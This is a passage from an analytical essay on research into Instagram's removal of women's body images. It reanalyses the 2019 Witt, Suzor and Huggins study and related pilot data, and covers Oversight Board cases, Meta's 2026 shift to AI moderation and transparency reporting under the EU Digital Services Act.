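Repeated review can have a similar effect. The Oversight Board's *Gender identity and nudity* (2023) concerned two Instagram pictures of a transgender and non-binary couple with bare chests and covered nipples. Reviewers cleared one picture after three user reports, but another reviewer removed it after a fourth. Meta's software sent the other picture for human review three times, and the third reviewer removed it. Meta later accepted that both removals were mistakes. If each review had an independent 5 per cent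 chance of wrongly removing a picture, the chance of wrongful removal over five reviews would be about 23 per cent. More reports can therefore make wrongful removal more likely, even if no reviewer considers how many there were.

These cases also show that users, reviewers and software sometimes all contribute to the removal of one image. Software flagged the couple's second picture, users reported it and a person removed it. By the time the Board asked, Meta could not say which rules each automated system involved had been enforcing.

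Suzor joined the Oversight Board in 2020, the year after the Instagram study appeared. Panels of five members prepare the Board's decisions and a majority of the Board must approve them, so they are not necessarily Suzor's own views. The breast cancer and Indigenous women decisions do not cite the study, but the gender identity decision does. In that decision, the Board disclosed that one of its members had co-written one of the cited studies, and wrote that these studies found that enforcement errors disproportionately affect women and LGBTQI+ people. Witt, Suzor and Huggins compared images of women only with one another and could not establish which removals were errors, so their data cannot support that claim.

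### A feminist critique of automated moderation

In *A Misogynistic Glitch?*, Golunova (2025), a legal scholar at Maastricht University, argues more broadly against relying on software and challenges the claim that automated moderation makes social media more welcoming to women. Classifiers depend on the categories that platforms define, and Golunova argues that platforms define misogyny crudely and are slow to recognise new kinds of abuse. The software also has difficulty with context and intention, so it misses abuse disguised in coded language and removes posts in which women describe or condemn violence against them.

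Golunova argues that platforms choose who sees a post in arbitrary and opaque ways, and that this has reduced the visibility of women's posts about abortion and pictures of women's bodies. For the claim about pictures, Golunova cites Gianluca Mauro and Hilke Schellmann's 2023 Guardian investigation of image-analysis software.

Golunova's article draws on feminist theory and other people's research and contains no new measurements. It explains why software might treat women unfairly but does not show how often Instagram's software does so. The article accepts that automation will be necessary for the foreseeable future. It proposes giving users their own tools for filtering abuse, improving training data and doing more research on reducing bias.

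### Meta's use of AI in 2026

Meta has since moved much of its moderation from people to AI. In June 2026 the company said that AI did half of its content review and that the share would grow by the end of the year (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*). The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026) summarises a Financial Times report that Meta wanted large language models to take over more than 90 per cent of review for specific content formats. Both headlines are broader than that plan, which was limited to those formats.

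Constantin (2026), in *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, reported in July that Meta's AI was deleting Facebook and Instagram accounts by mistake, and that users could often appeal only to more AI. One mistake can now remove more than one picture, so it is more important for anyone repeating the Instagram study to record which account each picture came from.

In November, Meta employees told the Guardian that the AI systems often missed nuance, especially in languages other than English, and removed posts they should have left up. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, also quotes Meta's reply that in its latest tests the new systems made 13 per cent fewer mistakes than human reviewers and found 10 per cent more violations.

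Meta's figures are averages, with no separate results for nudity or body type. An overall improvement could hide a worse result for one group. Suppose that human reviewers made 1,000 mistakes, 100 of them about pictures of larger women. Software that made 870 mistakes would make 13 per cent fewer overall, even if it made 200 about those pictures.

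## How later research and regulation took up the study

### Witt's conference paper and thesis

In October 2019, a few months after the journal article appeared, Witt presented the method at the Association of Internet Researchers' conference in Brisbane. The conference paper reports the same removal rates but discusses the difficulties of the research at greater length, including the ethical problem that treating pictures of women of similar size as alike sets aside differences such as race, age and disability.

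In footnotes to the journal article, Witt and colleagues accept that some of the people they coded as women might not identify as women, and that a woman might describe her own body differently from the coder. The conference paper gives the number of coded images as 4,994, which is probably a misprint because the three groups it lists add up to 4,944.

Witt's doctoral thesis, *The Rule of Law in Platform Governance* (2020), extended the work to pictures that Instagram's rules explicitly prohibited or explicitly allowed. In *Images of Post-Mastectomy Scarring on Instagram*, Witt and Rivera (2020) summarise its finding that moderation was inconsistent across both kinds.

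Prohibited pictures and explicitly allowed pictures each avoid a weakness of the original study. If a prohibited picture is still online after a month, Instagram has evidently not removed it, so deletion by users cannot confuse that part of the result. With explicitly allowed pictures, it is harder to argue that the coder misread a vague rule. But when an allowed picture disappears, the researcher still does not know whether Instagram or the user removed it.

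### The pilot study of mastectomy scars

Pictures of mastectomy scars were among the few things that Instagram's guidelines explicitly allowed. Witt and Yonaira Rivera, a communication researcher at Rutgers University, wanted to know whether Instagram removed these pictures at different rates depending on the woman's skin tone or whether she had tattoos on her breasts. Some women use tattoos to cover the scars or recreate a nipple.

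The researchers followed the 2019 procedure with 16 new hashtags, including #breastcancersurvivor and #mastectomytattoo. They went through 4,410 images and found only 74 that met their criteria. They rated skin tone on an 11-point scale from 0 (albinism) to 10 (the darkest possible skin). The coders agreed on 78 per cent of these ratings and on all of the judgements about whether an image showed a tattoo.

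About a month after collection, 31 of the 74 images (41.9 per cent) were gone. This figure cannot safely be compared with the 22 per cent in the 2019 study, because Witt and Rivera do not say whether they deliberately over-represented removed images among the 4,410, as the earlier study had done in its sample. If they did, 41.9 per cent overestimates the removal rate.

The paper states that 67.7 per cent of the images without tattoos were removed, compared with 32.3 per cent of those with tattoos. These cannot both be removal rates. There were 44 images without tattoos, and 67.7 per cent of 44 is about 30. Adding the 10 removed images with tattoos would make 40, but only 31 images disappeared in total. The percentages appear to be shares of those 31: 21 had no tattoo (67.7 per cent) and 10 had one (32.3 per cent). On that reading the removal rates were:

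- without tattoos: 21 of 44, or 47.7 per cent
- with tattoos: 10 of 30, or 33.3 per cent.

The printed chi-square value is 2.03, but these counts give 1.52. A split of 43 and 31 matches the printed value, so one image may have changed groups between the count and the test. Neither value is statistically significant. With so few images, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 8 points in the opposite direction to 37 points in this one.

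The result for skin tone is just as uncertain. The odds of removal rose by a factor of 1.21 for each step towards darker skin. Over five steps that would multiply the odds by about 2.6, a large difference if it were real. But the p-value was 0.31, so a pattern at least this strong would appear in almost a third of such samples even if skin tone made no difference. Most of the pictures showed white women, which left few pictures of women with darker skin for comparison.

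Witt and Rivera planned a larger study for late 2020, with new hashtags to find more women with darker skin. They do not appear to have published it. The abstract by Witt and Rivera (2024) in Deakin University's online repository still describes only the pilot.

### What other scholars made of the study

Gerrard and Thornham (2020), in *Content moderation*, write about the same subject and cite other work by Suzor, but not the Instagram article. They collected 975 images from Instagram, Pinterest and Tumblr by searching for terms related to eating disorders. They argue that platforms' rules, search results and recommendations combine to police women's bodies, in combinations they call "sexist assemblages". When they searched Pinterest for "proana", short for pro-anorexia, the site blocked the search and offered help, but also suggested "skinny body goals".

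Gerrard and Thornham's article suggests an explanation for the 2019 result that Witt, Suzor and Huggins do not list among its possible causes. Since 2012 Instagram has had rules against posts that promote eating disorders, and it removes posts and accounts that it thinks break them. These rules would probably affect pictures of thin women most, and the study collected pictures from #thin and #skinny. Gerrard and Thornham note that it is often hard to tell whether a picture promotes eating disorders without its caption. The coders in the Instagram study judged pictures out of context, so they could have judged a picture acceptable when Instagram had removed it for its caption. The study would have counted that picture as a potential false positive. Nobody seems to have tested how often this happened.

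Some later writing makes the study sound more conclusive than it was. In the abstract of the conference paper, Witt says that concerns about arbitrariness and bias "might not be unfounded". Academic writing about the #IWantToSeeNyome campaign has quoted the matching sentence in the paper as "are not unfounded", which presents a possibility as a finding. Readers could then mistake the next sentence, which reports that the results are statistically significant, for proof of discrimination. Statistical significance means only that chance is an unlikely explanation for the results.

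Witt and Rivera describe complaints that Instagram arbitrarily removes pictures of women's bodies, especially those outside the norm, and then write that recent research suggests these claims might not be unfounded. Their wording could lead to a different misreading of the 2019 study. The study supports the complaint about inconsistency, but not the claim that Instagram removed pictures of larger women more readily, since those pictures disappeared least often. It also did not prove that Instagram was biased against anyone.

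### The #IWantToSeeNyome campaign

In 2020 Nyome Nicholas-Williams, a plus-size Black model in London, posted a portrait by the photographer Alexandra Cameron. Instagram removed it almost at once under its policy on exposed breasts. Nicholas-Williams, Cameron and the campaigner Gina Martin argued that Instagram censored plus-size Black women more often than thin white women in similar poses. They asked their followers to post the same portrait and to send a screenshot if Instagram took it down. They recorded about 1,000 removals. They sent Instagram the screenshots and pictures of thin white women in the same pose, and asked the company to change its policy.

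The campaign's claim and the 2019 study can both be right. Witt and colleagues did not code race, so their rate for Overweight women is an average over women of all races. Suppose one in ten of the pictures in that group showed a Black woman, and 30 per cent of those disappeared, compared with 9.3 per cent of the rest. The average would still be 11.4 per cent, the figure in the study, but pictures of larger Black women would disappear more often than pictures of thin women overall, whose rate was 24.1 per cent. The study would probably also have missed Nicholas-Williams's portrait, because Instagram removed it so quickly.

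The campaign's participants knew that Instagram, not the user, had taken the picture down, which is evidence the study lacked. But they sent in screenshots only when the portrait was removed, so there is no count of the copies that stayed up. All 1,000 removals were of the same picture, so most may have followed from one decision if Instagram's software recognised copies of an image the company had already removed. The pictures of thin white women show that some stayed up, but not how often Instagram removed similar ones.

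A better test would combine the two approaches. Volunteers could post matched pictures of women who differed in size and race, record what happened to every picture, including those that stayed up, and keep any notices they received. The researchers would then know who removed each picture and how many could have been removed.

### What the study's authors asked Instagram to do

Witt, Suzor and Huggins end their article with advice to Instagram. Much of it follows from their six values: Instagram should write clearer rules with examples, publish its reviewers' guidelines, give users a say and let them appeal. They also want the company to explain the reasons for its rules and guide users on when to report a post, so that people apply Instagram's rules rather than their personal values.

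Witt and colleagues proposed a public notice on each missing post, like the one on YouTube, which they call a "tombstone". Of their proposals, this would have helped their own research most. Researchers still rely on such messages where platforms provide them. Rogers (2025) calls this "trace research" in *Content Moderation across Social Media Platforms* and gives an example of how much the wording matters. A notice that a video "has been removed" may indicate that the user took it down, while one that it "has been disabled" may indicate that the platform did.

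Instagram introduced a form of appeal. In October 2020 the Breasties, a nonprofit, complained that Instagram was still taking down its community's pictures and stories, even though the two were in talks about the problem. Refinery29 (2020) reported that the group urged members to press the "request review" button that appeared after Instagram flagged a post, so that a person would check the post instead of a bot. Such an appeal can correct a mistake, but only if the user notices it and requests a review. It also leaves no public record of how often such mistakes happen.

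### What the Digital Services Act changed

The European Union's Digital Services Act has made some of this advice compulsory. When a platform removes or restricts a post, Article 17 requires it to give the user a statement of reasons, including the law or platform rule it relied on. This should be much more useful than Instagram's old standard notice. Article 20 requires platforms to handle complaints about these decisions and forbids them to decide those complaints by automated means alone. According to news reports in 2026, Meta's users could often appeal only to more AI. If this applied to users in the EU, it would be hard to reconcile with Article 20.

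Platforms must also send their statements of reasons to a public database, which opened in September 2023, and publish regular transparency reports. Sekwenz, Wagner and de Bruijn (2025), in *From Reports to Reality*, compiled the figures from Instagram's first four reports. The table shows removals under Instagram's rules on adult nudity and sexual activity.

| Instagram's report | Removals | Automated removals | Automated share |
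|---|---|---|---|
| First | 950,816 | 852,471 | 89.7% |
| Second | 1,150,038 | 1,057,008 | 91.9% |
| Third | 1,351,522 | 1,213,764 | 89.8% |
| Fourth | 898,264 | 778,404 | 86.7% |

According to these figures, software carried out roughly nine in ten of Instagram's nudity removals in the EU. Its influence was unknown in 2019. The figures do not show how many removals were mistakes or break removals down by gender or body type.

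The reports also roughly indicate how common removals were for other reasons, which a coder could not have seen. The fourth report lists 145,848 removals for infringing intellectual property, about a sixth as many as under the nudity rules. It lists 51,638 for suicide, self-injury and eating disorders together, so the eating disorder rules account for a small share of removals across Instagram. That share could be much larger under a hashtag such as #thin.

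Sekwenz and colleagues question how reliable the reports are. They tested whether the numbers within a report add up, whether they agree with other sources such as the database, and whether they remain comparable over time. In the first report, the listed categories fell about 71.4 million short of the stated total of 76.3 million removals. By the fourth, the gap was under 150,000.

These gaps may not be counting errors, since the total included "other violations" that the table did not list, and the first report had no line for spam, which accounted for 29.6 million removals in the second. But Sekwenz and colleagues point out that the EU's reporting rules require totals to equal the sum of their categories. They also found major discrepancies between the database and the second and third reports. Instagram also changed its categories. Eating disorders appear by name only in the fourth report,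 so readers cannot track removals under that rule from the start.

Guidance for users who report posts shows less sign of progress. The Act requires platforms to accept notices about illegal content, and Instagram's fourth report records 163,760 notices, which led to 38,975 removals. The largest group, 61,888 notices, came under "Other Illegal Content", a category that Sekwenz and colleagues criticise as too vague to show what users were complaining about. Because these notices concern illegal content, they reveal little about ordinary reports of pictures that users consider indecent.

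### Whether an outsider could now tell who removed a picture

If Witt, Suzor and Huggins repeated their study using only public information, they still could not tell Instagram's removals from users' deletions. Instagram sends its statement of reasons to the person who posted the picture. As Rogers explains, entries in the public database amount to category counts and contain no reference to the removed posts. A researcher with a list of missing pictures therefore cannot look them up there.

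A reference to each post would largely solve the problem for posts that the Act covers. If a missing picture had an entry in the database, researchers would know that Instagram had removed it. Otherwise, the user would probably have deleted it. Publishing the references could reveal whose pictures Instagram had removed for nudity, but giving them only to approved researchers would reduce that risk.

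The Act provides for researchers to obtain data that platforms do not publish. The access is meant for research on systemic risks in the EU, which include harm to fundamental rights, so a study of unequal treatment of women could qualify. For each missing picture, the researchers would need to know only whether Instagram or the user removed it, under which rule, and whether software made the decision. In the 2025 collection edited by Rogers, however, researchers were unable to use the new access provisions. They worked instead with scraping, marketing dashboards and profiles they had invented for research.

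Researchers can also ask users what happened to missing pictures, as Witt and colleagues suggested. A user whose picture has disappeared knows whether she deleted it, and in the EU she should have a statement of reasons if Instagram removed it. Researchers could check that statement rather than rely on her memory. But users who lost their accounts or felt strongly about a removal might be more or less likely to reply than others, so researchers would have to compare those who replied with those who did not.
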